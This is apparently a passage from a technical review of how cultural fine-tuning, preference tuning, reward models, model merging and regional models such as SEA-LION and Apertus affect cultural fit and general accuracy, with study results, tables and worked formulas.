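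Much of the difference between these results and those of Adilazuarda and colleagues lies in the scoring. Adilazuarda and colleagues scored the untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 45, while Nie and colleagues scored what appears to be the same model at 68. Changing the metric from accuracy to F1 can't account for a 23-point gap in a model that always gives a usable answer, so the prompt, the number of worked examples or the compressed 4-bit version that Adilazuarda and colleagues trained probably contributed. If a test misses a third of what a model can do, its scores will also be affected by changes in how the model answers. Nie and colleagues' maths scoring, by contrast, accepts a correct number wherever it appears in the reply.

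The training datasets also differed in how much the model's answers had to change. A country's survey answers may differ from the model's on almost any question. Nie and colleagues changed the ratings for only one of ten values, and the remaining examples repeated answers the model already gave. That repetition probably limited the damage, so their result may understate the damage from tuning to a country, since no nation differs from a model in just one value.

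Training length and adapter size don't explain the gap, because Nie and colleagues lost less accuracy than Adilazuarda and colleagues despite training more intensively on most settings. They used an adapter rank of 256, four times as high, and allowed up to ten passes through the data rather than six, although training stopped early if it brought no further improvement. Their scaling factor s was also at least eight times as large. Only their learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was lower, by half.

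Nie and colleagues trained a control adapter on the same examples with no ratings changed and used it as the baseline for the Reddit posts, but their table of MMLU scores omits it. The loss of one to two points could therefore come from changing values or simply from fine-tuning on thousands of one-digit answers.

### Helping one group and harming another

A model can keep its general knowledge and still become worse for some of its users. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained adapters for the personas that each model served worst and then checked how this affected the other personas.

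The five personas that Bielik-11B represented least accurately were all Americans aged 18 to 64, and four were men. The researchers took 236 survey questions unrelated to religion and paired each question with each persona's most common answer, which gave 1,180 training examples. They then tested the model on the importance of God. The distance between its answers and the real ones shrank for all five personas, by 16.8% on average. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it fell from 0.365 to 0.289.

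Meanwhile, the distance grew for 20 of the 23 Chinese personas, and the Chinese average worsened by 50.2%. The distance for Chinese men over 65 with little education more than tripled to 0.439, which is worse than any American persona had been before training. The five worst-served personas were now all older Chinese people, four of them over 65. Results for Slovaks, whose views on religion are close to those of Americans, improved by 10.4%, although the training did not target them.

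These differences barely show in the overall averages. The mean change for the 58 personas outside the training set was not statistically significant, because Slovak gains offset much of the Chinese losses. The adapter improved the fit for five groups of Americans but made the model's overall fit slightly worse, raising the average distance across all 63 personas by about 0.013.

Bielik improved on a question about God after training with no religious questions. Czolgowski and Iyasele interpret this as a sign that it had learned something general about American culture, but a simpler explanation is that the adapter raised everyone's ratings. Bielik had been giving Americans ratings that were too low, and a general increase would make its answers more accurate for Americans and Slovaks and less accurate for the Chinese, most of whom give very low ratings. Czolgowski and Iyasele found this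 pattern, and they describe the change as a general upward shift.

The Qwen3-4B results support the same conclusion. After the researchers trained the model on 1,003 answers from Chinese personas, it rated God as more important. This worsened the fit for four of the five Chinese personas the training was meant to help, by an average of 13.9% across all five, and improved it for 15 of the 17 American personas. The researchers suggest that a 4-billion-parameter model may be too small to benefit, but also note that Qwen started from a worse position and had fewer examples. The experiment used only one survey question and two models, so it can't separate these explanations. It also didn't test general accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the training reduced the models' capabilities.

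A shift in survey answers is weak evidence of cultural learning in any case, because almost any fine-tuning produces one. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, trained mT5-small, a multilingual model with only 0.3 billion parameters, on 2,000 sentences at a time. Sentences from Wikipedia or news articles changed 7% to 35% of its answers to 237 survey questions, depending on the language of the questions. Passages from the Bible or the Quran changed 9% to 43%. Only 14% of the changes were specific to one training language. The model is tiny by present standards, and larger ones may be more stable. But a researcher who wants to show that survey training has taught a model about Egypt needs to compare it with a model trained on something else. (Zhang and colleagues analyse a further trade-off, between cultural alignment and the diversity of a model's answers.)

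### Mixing in general data

To protect against forgetting, researchers usually mix general examples into the training data, so that training still covers the model's existing skills. In *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one general example for every three cultural ones. They aimed to improve cultural knowledge and used no survey answers.

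Their method relies on the fact that a model may know something in one language and fail to produce it in another. They had Llama write questions about a culture, translated each into the local language, and had Llama answer several times in both. They then measured how much the answers in each language agreed:

C = average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of answers i and j

Here eᵢ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of answer i, and cos is the cosine similarity of two such lists. They assumed that the language with the higher C was more reliable. They translated the most typical answer in that language into the other language, and trained Llama to criticise and correct its own weaker answer. Answers that agree can still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Even so, choosing answers this way scored about three points higher in English than choosing them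 at random.

On a test of everyday cultural knowledge covering 16 countries and regions, the score for English questions rose from 53.6% to 58.9%. In local languages the average barely changed, from 45.7% to 45.9%, because gains in languages such as Spanish offset losses in others, such as Amharic, where the score fell from 4.2% to 1.7%. Soegeng and colleagues attribute the losses in Hausa, Assamese and Sundanese to forgetting caused by too few training examples. Assam and West Java had one each.

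They checked general ability with two multilingual tests. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, fell from 49.3% to 48.4%, averaged over 30 languages. On Global MMLU it fell from 54.8% to 53.4% over 15 languages, with a drop of 6.25 points in Arabic and 0.5 in English. Arabic had received the most training, since over a quarter of the cultural examples were about Algeria, nearly all of them in the local language. But Japanese lost 2.5 points with no Japanese cultural examples at all, so the amount of training can't fully explain the losses. The test appears to be the smaller version of Global MMLU, in which half the questions are culturally sensitive. The results don't separate the two halves, so the Arabic loss could be in reasoning or in facts about the United States.

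The small average loss is encouraging, but Soegeng and colleagues never trained a version without the general examples, so they can't show that mixing them in prevented a larger loss. Adilazuarda and colleagues can't show this either, because they mixed one kind of cultural data with another, and the survey examples seem to have helped by restoring the answer format. Nie and colleagues used a related technique, rehearsing unchanged ratings, but they also had no version without it.

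### Separate adapters and lighter updates

Keeping one adapter per culture could limit each adapter's side effects. If the Bielik adapter ran only for American users, its effect on Chinese users would not matter. The developer could also switch it off for maths questions, provided the system can recognise them. None of these studies tests such a system.

The evidence conflicts on whether separate training for each culture works better than joint training. In *CultureLLM*, separate models beat the joint one. Adilazuarda and colleagues found the reverse for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a single adapter trained on all ten cultures scored 34.57 on the cultural test and the separate adapters averaged 27.98. The base model did about equally well with joint or separate training. The joint adapter had ten times as many examples as each separate one, which may have mattered more than any interference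 between cultures. Pooling looks most useful where data is scarce, as it usually is for the cultures that models serve worst.

Another common recommendation is to use lighter updates, on the theory that a smaller change to the weights preserves more of the original model. Three of the studies trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B and measured its general knowledge before and after.

| Study | Training data | Rank | Learning rate | Change in score |
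|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adilazuarda and colleagues | Survey answers | 64 | 0.0002 | −2.6 on MMLU (F1) |
| Nie and colleagues | Value ratings | 256 | 0.0001 | −1.3 on MMLU |
| Soegeng and colleagues | Cultural and general questions | 16 | 0.00001 | −1.4 on Global MMLU |

Soegeng and colleagues used a sixteenth of the rank and a tenth of the learning rate that Nie and colleagues used, but accuracy fell about as much. Nobody has shown that lighter updates reduce the loss, though the table can't rule it out because the studies also used different data and tests.

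To run the missing experiment, a developer could train one model on the same survey answers at several ranks, with and without general examples, and include a control that rehearses the model's own answers. At the speed of Czolgowski and Iyasele's training, a dozen such runs would fit into an afternoon. Scoring them would take longer, because the developer would have to report results on culturally sensitive and agnostic questions separately, count unusable answers, and check every population the model serves, not only the one it was tuned for.

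## Preference data, reward models and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy answers, while preference tuning trains it on comparisons in which a judge has rated one answer better than another. The judge may be a native speaker, a student or another language model, and the judge's preferences become the training target. In *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), for example, two people made nearly all the judgements about Arab culture.

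### From paired answers to an updated model

The developer starts with a set of prompts and at least two answers to each. A judge picks the better answer, and the pairs then train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single score r. The scores of answers A and B imply a probability that the judge would choose A:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that A beats B is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log P(chosen beats rejected), which is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. This formula has no term for truth or culture, so the reward model learns whatever separates chosen answers from rejected ones, which may be their values but may also be their length or tone.

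Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to update the chat model. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the chat model generates several answers to the same prompt and the reward model scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in small steps. If every answer gets the same score, comparing them provides no training signal.

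Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It trains the chat model on the pairs with the same formula, but replaces the score with

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model being tuned gives to answer y, π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a constant. The chosen answer has to gain probability relative to the rejected one, compared with where both started.

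### Whose judgements go in

Guo and colleagues collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, covering social norms, everyday habits, opinions, proverbs and local people and things. Native speakers rated answers from nine models on a scale from 1 to 10, and the best and worst answers to each question became a training pair. After DPO, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on Chinese questions rose from 3.78 to 4.88 out of 10, and Gemma-2-9B's from 6.49 to 6.89. Mistral-7B's rose only from 3.53 to 3.61. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference tuning works only if the model already has some cultural knowledge. That is plausible, but starting scores can't fully explain the gains, because Llama started almost as low as Mistral and improved the most.

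The same data worked badly for supervised fine-tuning, which lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on Chinese questions from 7.29 to 5.40. DPO raised the score from the same baseline to 7.61. Guo and colleagues also report that DPO did not reduce the models' overall abilities, as measured by general language benchmarks.

Few developers collect judgements from each culture they serve, and many use a ready-made reward model. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that can serve as reward models, including GPT-4.1 mini and two open reward models. The models compared pairs of answers that took opposite sides on questions from the Inglehart–Welzel map and also varied in style. With no information about the user, the reward models strongly favoured secular answers, and also long and confident ones. Yet by the study's classification, 41% of World Values Survey respondents hold traditional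 and survival values, and only 29% hold secular and self-expressive ones. A developer who uses such a reward model without adjusting it will therefore push a chat model away from the values of the largest group.

Describing the user to the model helps only partly. Given a full profile of about 200 value statements and four style preferences, the best model picked the right answer less than 75% of the time. Its accuracy exceeded 99% when the profile contained only the relevant statements, although the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged without error under that condition. When values and style pointed to different answers, the models tended to follow style.

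The lean comes from pretraining as well as from annotators. A reward model usually begins as a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of reward models' biases to that stage. Replacing American raters with Egyptian ones may therefore leave part of the lean in place.

### How reward models fail on culture

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that measures these failures. It has 8,576 prompts from ten cultures, each represented by a language, and covers everyday knowledge, values, safety and language such as idioms. For each prompt, a reward model must pick the right answer from four, so guessing scores 25%. Language models wrote the right answers from reference material about the culture and the wrong ones from deliberately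 mismatched material.

Qwen3-235B scored highest at 76.5%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 at 75.9%. Both are general language models used as judges. The best model trained specifically to output scores reached 73.0%. All the leading models did well on safety. Values were the hardest area, and results there varied most between cultures.

The researchers altered 300 answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures to test what affects the scores. A score should change a lot when the central cultural fact is changed, but very little when the culture's name is removed or the answer is translated or rephrased. The best reward models followed this pattern, but the weaker ones' scores changed more with the culture's name, the language and the wording than with the fact. Tuning a chat model against a weaker reward model could teach it to mention Egypt often without describing it accurately.

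CARB scores predict how well a tuned model does on cultural tests. The researchers tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO 17 times, using a different reward model each time. The reward models' CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the tuned models' results on cultural tests (r² > 0.6). Scores on M-RewardBench, a translated test of general reward accuracy, accounted for less than 10%. A developer can therefore use CARB to shortlist reward models without a full training run for each. But the study reports only cultural tests of the tuned models. Running MMLU on the same 17 models would have shown directly whether reward models that are better on culture reduce accuracy more elsewhere.

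The paper does report general accuracy for its own reward model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to write out the cultural criteria for a good answer before choosing one. Training raised the model's score from 62.6% to 78.8% on CARB, which tests cultural judgement, and from 77.1% to 80.4% on M-RewardBench, which tests general judgement. The training data included general preference pairs, which may explain the gain on M-RewardBench. Much of the CARB gain probably came from the data too, because an existing reasoning method retrained on comparable data reached 75.5% on CARB.

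### Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization

Training a reward model for a small country is also difficult because most judgements from that country match those from elsewhere, and some of the exceptions are mistakes. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCPO, a method intended to separate the informative disagreements from the rest. It uses an existing "global" reward model as a reference for mainstream preferences.

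SCPO first filters the country's pairs. It drops a pair if the global model already gives the chosen answer a high enough probability of winning, with the threshold set at 50% or, in a tuned version, 70%. It then gives each remaining pair a weight:

W = min(e^((r₊ − r₋)/T), 1)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the global model's scores for the answers that the country's rater chose and rejected, and T controls how sharply the weight falls as the disagreement grows. The new reward model is trained to minimise −W × log P(chosen beats rejected), averaged over the pairs. For example, a South African asked whether rich people control the government and preferred an answer calling the topic complex to one saying that some wealthy people have significant influence. The global model scored the two answers −0.34 and 1.06 respectively. With T = 1 the weight is e^(−1.40), or 0.25, so the pair counts a quarter as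 much as one on which the global model is indifferent. The reasoning is that a small disagreement is more likely to reflect culture and a large one to reflect error. Some of the largest disagreements did involve garbled or abusive answers, but a deeply held local view would also lose weight.

The data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated chatbots' answers. Oh and colleagues used seven countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. All the conversations were in English, so the Chilean data, for example, covers only Chileans who were willing to chat in English. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with people from each country, averaged over the seven. Disputed pairs are those on which the global model disagreed with the rater.

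| Training | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, disputed pairs | Tülu 3, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.55% | 0%, by definition | 62.55% |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.12% | 27.37% | 62.86% |
| Filtering only | 46.87% | 63.01% | 39.11% |
| Weighting only | 61.13% | 18.21% | 63.01% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.72% | 40.57% | 61.36% |
| Same, with tuned settings | 63.42% | 28.69% | 61.79% |

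The paper reports gains of up to 7 points, which matches Mexico's result with the OpenAssistant model. The average gain over ordinary fine-tuning is 1.3 points at best for OpenAssistant and 0.15 for the larger Tülu 3. Even the 1.3 may be an overestimate, since the tuned settings are the ones that scored highest on the test data. Filtering alone did worse than chance, presumably because a model trained only on disagreements learns to reverse the global model's choices.

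The untuned combination raised agreement on disputed pairs from 27% to 41% with no loss overall. By a rough calculation from the averages, however, its accuracy on undisputed pairs fell from about 87% to 78%. This is the closest the study comes to measuring a trade-off. It includes no general reward benchmark, and Oh and colleagues did not use their reward models to tune a chat model, so the effect on accuracy in knowledge and reasoning is unknown.

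### Reducing cultural harm

In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) had the narrower goal of stopping small models from giving insulting or stereotyped answers about cultures. Their test questions are loaded, such as how Arab xenophobia keeps Arabs from accepting new technologies. For the training pairs, they took safe answers from two Llama models and harmful ones from a Mistral model they had told to be harmful. Where both answers were safe, GPT-4 chose between them. Student annotators had checked the test questions, but the standard for a good answer in the training pairs came largely from other language models.

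The paper's headline result is that harmful outputs from Mistral-7B-v0.2 fell from 71.96% to 3.07%, but the first figure comes from the local test, which has questions written for a particular culture, and the second comes from the global test, which has the same questions about every culture. The table compares results from the same test, for single questions. ORPO is ordinary supervised training with an added penalty on the rejected answer.

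| Model and test | Untuned | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, local | 71.96% | 38.67% | 2.35% |
| Mistral-7B, global | 17.69% | 14.74% | 3.07% |
| Llama-2-7B, local | 34.99% | 14.11% | 2.17% |
| Llama-2-7B, global | 36.12% | 11.55% | 1.23% |
| Phi-4B, local | 35.64% | 56.40% | 2.42% |
| Phi-4B, global | 9.34% | 32.56% | 3.07% |

ORPO's actual effect on Mistral's local score was slightly larger than the headline figure, but results depended heavily on the method. DPO removed only about half of Mistral's harmful answers on the local test and made Phi much worse on both tests.

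Banerjee and colleagues measured general ability, and it barely changed. Mistral's MMLU score went from 62.0% to 61.6% after DPO and 61.9% after ORPO. Its score on GSM8K, a school maths test, went from 51.9% to 51.5% and 51.8% respectively. Across three models and four benchmarks, no score fell by more than 0.8 points. Tuning also didn't make the models refuse more harmless requests. Its effect on helpfulness is unknown, because the paper gives no rating for the untuned models. GPT-4 and human raters gave the tuned models high marks, 5 out of 5 for ORPO and 4.5 for DPO.

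This is encouraging evidence about cultural tuning that does not require a model to adopt one population's values over another's. Refusing to insult Arabs, for example, is acceptable in both Cairo and Oslo. Matching Egyptian views on child-rearing may require a larger change to the model.

### CultureRL and rewards based on survey norms

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CultureRL*, used reinforcement learning to make that larger change. They selected 62 World Values Survey questions on which countries' most common answers differ, turned each country's most common answer into a statement, and grouped the statements into eight themes. One statement for Iraq is that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. During training, Qwen2.5-3B answered a question, and GPT-4o-mini compared its answer with the target country's statements on the nearest theme. The reward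 was 1 if the answer supported at least one statement, −1 if it contradicted any, and 0 if it was irrelevant or evasive. Because only answers that support the most common view earn a reward, this design could also collapse the variation in a model's answers.

The researchers compared this with supervised fine-tuning on survey answers, using the same questions from *CultureLLM*. The table averages their results over nine countries.

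| Model | Similarity to survey answers (higher is better) | Distance on Hofstede's dimensions (lower is better) | Content moderation, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 72.5 | 245.9 | 41.2 |
| Fine-tuned, one model per country | 75.9 | 163.5 | 42.7 |
| CultureRL, one model per country | 79.5 | 120.0 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned, one joint model | 79.5 | 135.0 | 42.1 |
| CultureRL, one joint model | 82.8 | 117.7 | 48.2 |

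CultureRL did better than fine-tuning on all three tests. The gain on survey answers is the least surprising, since the rewards came from the same survey. The gains on Hofstede's questionnaire and the moderation task, which involves labelling offensive or biased texts, are better evidence that the training generalized beyond that survey.

The models also differed in ordinary conversation. When asked whether someone who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral, the fine-tuned Iraqi model listed considerations, while the CultureRL model answered yes and cited Iraqi family values. GPT-4o rated CultureRL's open-ended answers better for most countries, but it judged them against the same kind of value statements used to produce the rewards.

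The reward was noisy. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 81% of 101 answers, all judged against Chinese norms. Roughly one reward in five may therefore have pushed the model in the wrong direction or not at all. The study didn't test general accuracy, so it can't show how much, if any, the 3-billion-parameter model lost alongside these gains.

### Combining accuracy and cultural fit

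Of these studies, only those by Guo and colleagues and by Banerjee and colleagues tested the general accuracy of their tuned chat models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested it only in reward models, and the SCPO and CultureRL studies did not test it. The missing measurement is capability loss, which *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates as the drop in a model's average score across several general benchmarks. To raise cultural alignment while keeping this loss small, a developer can include both goals in training.

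The most direct way is to add two rewards together:

R = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × cultural fit

Suppose a parent in a country where people defer to their elders asks whether to give a six-month-old honey, as the child's grandmother advises. Answer A correctly says that honey is unsafe before the first birthday, but also calls the grandmother ignorant. Answer B praises her experience and suggests asking a doctor some time. Say A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for cultural fit, and B scores 0.5 and 0.8.

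| Weight on culture (w) | Reward for A | Reward for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.59 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.68 | B |

The winner changes at w = 0.44 because the weight reflects how much the developer thinks a breach of manners matters; the facts about honey stay the same. The conflict arises partly because there are only two candidates. An answer that gives the warning and speaks respectfully of the grandmother might score 0.9 and 0.8, and it would beat both A and B at either weight. Sampling more answers, or writing better ones, can therefore help more than adjusting w. Where no such answer exists, the developer has to choose a weight, and training at several weights traces out a Pareto front.

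A drift penalty holds the tuned model close to the original. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' answers. The ideal result has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

If the original model answered the honey question with A 90% of the time and B 10%, then at w = 0.6 and β = 0.05 the tuned model gives B 65% of the time. With β = 0.2 it gives B only 18% of the time, although B still has the higher reward. A strong penalty can thus cancel most of the effect of the weight. The penalty also protects general ability only indirectly, because the software measures drift on the training prompts. If those prompts are all about culture, the model can get worse at algebra without increasing the penalty.

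Developers can cover that gap by including general material. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes preference tuning that mixes pairs on sensitive Korean topics with earlier reasoning data, and uses DPO with a drift penalty to protect reasoning. The training method may matter as much as the mixture. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large models for national use, found that plain supervised fine-tuning could quickly damage general ability even with general examples mixed in, while DPO was much more robust. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) likewise found that supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO gave a good balance between reducing local and global harms and keeping general performance. Training on the goals one after another is riskier, though *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) found that a second round of DPO sometimes weakened the first goal and sometimes left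 it unchanged or improved it.

Merging combines the goals after training. The developer tunes separate copies of one model, then averages their parameters. With two copies, the simplest version is

θ = (1 − λ) × θ_general + λ × θ_local

where θ stands for the parameters and λ for the local model's share. Trying another λ takes no further training, so a developer can test many settings cheaply. *BYOL* (2026) did this for Chichewa, a language spoken in Malawi. Accuracy in Chichewa rose from 36.9% with none of the local model to 51.7% at λ = 0.7. English accuracy peaked at λ = 0.3 and then declined, and the best overall balance was near 0.6.

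Those results concern language ability. For safety, *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) found that merging improved both safety and general performance across languages, but that the balance between the two depended on the merging method. Merging may work less well for values. When *Cultural Palette* (2024) merged versions of Qwen2.5-7B tuned to different continents, the merged model's cultural alignment was about 71% for Europe and 66% for Oceania, possibly because averaging weakens what is specific to each region.

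## Building a regional model

A developer serving one region can train a model from scratch, continue pretraining an existing model on regional text, or only post-train a finished model. Training from scratch gives the most control but costs the most. Post-training costs the least but leaves most of the model as its original makers built it.

*‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) describes several motives for building regional models. Europeans mainly want to keep personal data at home, while governments in the Middle East and much of Asia hope to grow a local industry. Smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off. None of these aims requires a model that shares local values. Budgets also vary. The founder of Votee AI, a Hong Kong company, put the cost of training its Cantonese model at around $250,000. Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's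 sovereign wealth fund, released an Arabic model that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built.

### What each route changes

| | From scratch | Continued pretraining | Post-training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | New | Inherited, sometimes extended | Inherited |
| Pretraining text | Developer's choice | Regional text on top of the original | Inherited |
| Instructions and preferences | Developer's choice | Developer's choice, sometimes merged with the original model's | Regional examples on top of the original's |
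| Main risk to accuracy | Too little data or computing power | Forgetting | Narrow examples, missing knowledge |

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. One that suits English and code tends to break words in other scripts into many fragments, which makes training and use more expensive because developers pay by the token. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a report on models for Southeast Asia, shows that the tokenizer its models inherited needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as AI Singapore's earlier one. A Tamil document that once took 2,000 tokens would now take about 10,000, more than the 8,192 that fitted into one training sequence.

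Extending the vocabulary avoids this but creates another risk, because every new token needs its own row of numbers in the model's input and output layers, and those rows start out untrained. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes how the developers of Evon v3.3, an Indian model, added tokens for Indian scripts and first trained the new rows without disturbing the rest of the model. They then continued pretraining on a mix of English and Indian-language text, and post-trained the model for instructions and reasoning.

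Forgetting usually starts with the training mix, because a model trained mostly on regional text gets less training on everything else. The Swallow project, which adapts open models to Japanese, uses a high proportion of Japanese text. To maintain the models' ability in maths and programming, its researchers created datasets of rewritten code and maths, which they describe in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025).

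Post-training alone cannot easily add what pretraining left out. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning that rewarded models for reasoning in Japanese. A Swallow model, which had extra Japanese pretraining, reasoned entirely in Japanese within a few hundred steps. Qwen3-8B, which lacked that pretraining, still reasoned in English after about 15,000 steps unless a task explicitly asked for Japanese. A reward can only reinforce behaviour the model sometimes produces. The same limit may apply to values if a model never gives the answer local people would prefer.

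Post-training is still a common choice when the model already knows the language. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026), for instance, uses *CARE*'s Arabic comparisons as part of its training data. It compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. GPT-4o then rates the tuned models' answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness, general quality and literacy, but these ratings would not show whether the models got worse at mathematics.

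### Southeast Asia: SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a publicly funded programme, built its 2026 models on Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 family. The smaller model has 30 billion parameters and the larger has 120 billion, but each uses only about a tenth of them per token. AI Singapore continued pretraining the smaller model on 150 billion tokens, which took about 3,700 GPU-hours, and the larger on 33.5 billion, which took about 6,000.

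The mix favoured instruction data in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese, with a sampling weight of 10 for each language. Each set of code, maths or reasoning data had a weight of 2.5, and translations between English and regional languages had a weight of at most 2 per language. The reasoning data was meant to protect the models' existing skills.

Post-training combined supervised fine-tuning with on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answer, and training moves it towards what a stronger teacher model would choose at each token. The teacher was Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. Finally, AI Singapore merged each tuned model with an Nvidia model of the same size.

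The table shows scores on SEA-HELM, a test suite that covers seven Southeast Asian languages. A score of zero is equivalent to random guessing. The last three columns are averages of the per-language scores in *SEA-LION-v4.8*.

| Model | Overall | Instruction following | Culture | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | 46.9 | 68.6 | 34.4 | 52.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30B | 46.1 | 58.0 | 39.8 | 50.5 |
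| SEA-LION, 30B | 51.6 | 75.1 | 38.8 | 51.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120B | 49.3 | 61.3 | 35.4 | 56.0 |
| SEA-LION, 120B | 63.4 | 76.3 | 56.1 | 69.0 |

The larger model improved in every language on both culture and knowledge. Burmese and Tamil, in which Nemotron 3 Super had scored very poorly, supplied about three-fifths of the overall gain. Some of the remaining gain may reflect an artificially low baseline. Nemotron 3 Super scored lower in Thai and Vietnamese than the much smaller Nano, so its scores probably understate its ability.

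The smaller model's results are mixed. Compared with Nano, its knowledge score fell by 8.3 points in Malay, 7.8 in Vietnamese and 3.9 in Thai, but rose by 7.0 in Filipino and 4.7 in Indonesian. The amount of training text doesn't explain this pattern, since Malay and Vietnamese were among the most heavily weighted languages and the continued pretraining had no dedicated Filipino data. AI Singapore attributes the Filipino gains mainly to transfer from other languages, but the post-training data included Filipino. On culture, the smaller model scored slightly below Lightning, an Nvidia model without AI Singapore's regional training.

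AI Singapore reports scores only for the finished models, so the separate effects of regional text, the teacher and merging are unknown. It also evaluates them only on SEA-HELM, which can detect a loss of knowledge in Malay but not a decline in mathematics in English.

The team also used merging in the previous generation of its models. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes how the team fine-tuned the Llama version of the regional model on instructions and then merged it with other models in several rounds. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was used twice, the second time as the base of the final merge. *OpenSeal* (2026) describes a different precaution in SeaLLM, another Southeast Asian family. SeaLLM's developers updated only the small set of parameters they had identified as specific to a language, and trained a separate version for each language.

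### Switzerland: Apertus

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre trained the first Apertus models from scratch in 2025, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. That is a hundred times as much text as AI Singapore used to adapt its 30-billion-parameter model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, which continues the pretraining with text, images and audio. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on about 4 trillion more tokens and the 70-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion more.

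Both general and local scores rose from the first version to the second, though not equally.

| Model | MMLU | MATH | SwitzerlandQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0, 8B | 60.6 | 19.0 | 63.1 |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | 70.5 | 41.2 | 64.6 |
| Apertus 1.0, 70B | 70.1 | 27.8 | 67.3 |
| Apertus 1.5, 70B | 76.5 | 52.9 | 69.8 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 90.5 | 78.7 | 77.8 |

Gemma 4, a general model from Google, has fewer than half as many parameters as the larger Apertus model but does better on knowledge of Switzerland. Apertus's developers use only openly available data, leave out material with restrictive licences and honour websites' requests not to be crawled, all of which limit what the model can learn. In return, they get a model whose data and training anyone can inspect. Given these limits, the gap doesn't mean that building for Switzerland damaged Apertus.

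Building a regional model also brings better support for a language that large companies have little reason to serve. Romansh, a Swiss national language, has six varieties. The researchers took 5,000 texts in each variety, translated them into German by machine, and trained the model to translate them back. On a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model's score for German into the Surmiran variety rose from 46.2 to 62.1. Gemma 4 scored 40.6. Scores for other languages fell between the two Apertus versions. English into Filipino dropped from 60.2 to 47.5, and English into Serbian in Cyrillic script dropped from 54.9 to 8.2. The Serbian score probably fell so far because the newer model wrote in Latin script.

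Apertus is also unusual in having a separate training stage for values. Its developers publish a charter of principles to guide the model's behaviour. In this stage, the last in training, Apertus answers a prompt, and a second model uses the charter to write feedback on how to improve the answer. Adding this feedback to the prompt changes the probabilities that Apertus assigns to the words of its answer. Training then teaches Apertus to assign the new probabilities without the feedback. The stage used 8,354 prompts on sensitive subjects and took two hours.

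Xu and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model after each stage of post-training, which makes it possible to see what each one did.

| After this stage | Charter | MMLU | MATH | SwitzerlandQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.4 | 65.8 | 35.2 | 65.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 66.6 | 39.7 | 64.4 |
| Preference tuning | 56.8 | 70.7 | 44.6 | 64.6 |
| Charter training | 66.7 | 70.6 | 41.4 | 64.6 |

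Charter training raised the values score by 9.9 points and lowered the mathematics score by 3.2, with no real change in general or Swiss knowledge. The loss in mathematics depends on how people use the model, since its MATH score rose from 59.3 to 60.3 over the same stage when it reasoned at length before answering.

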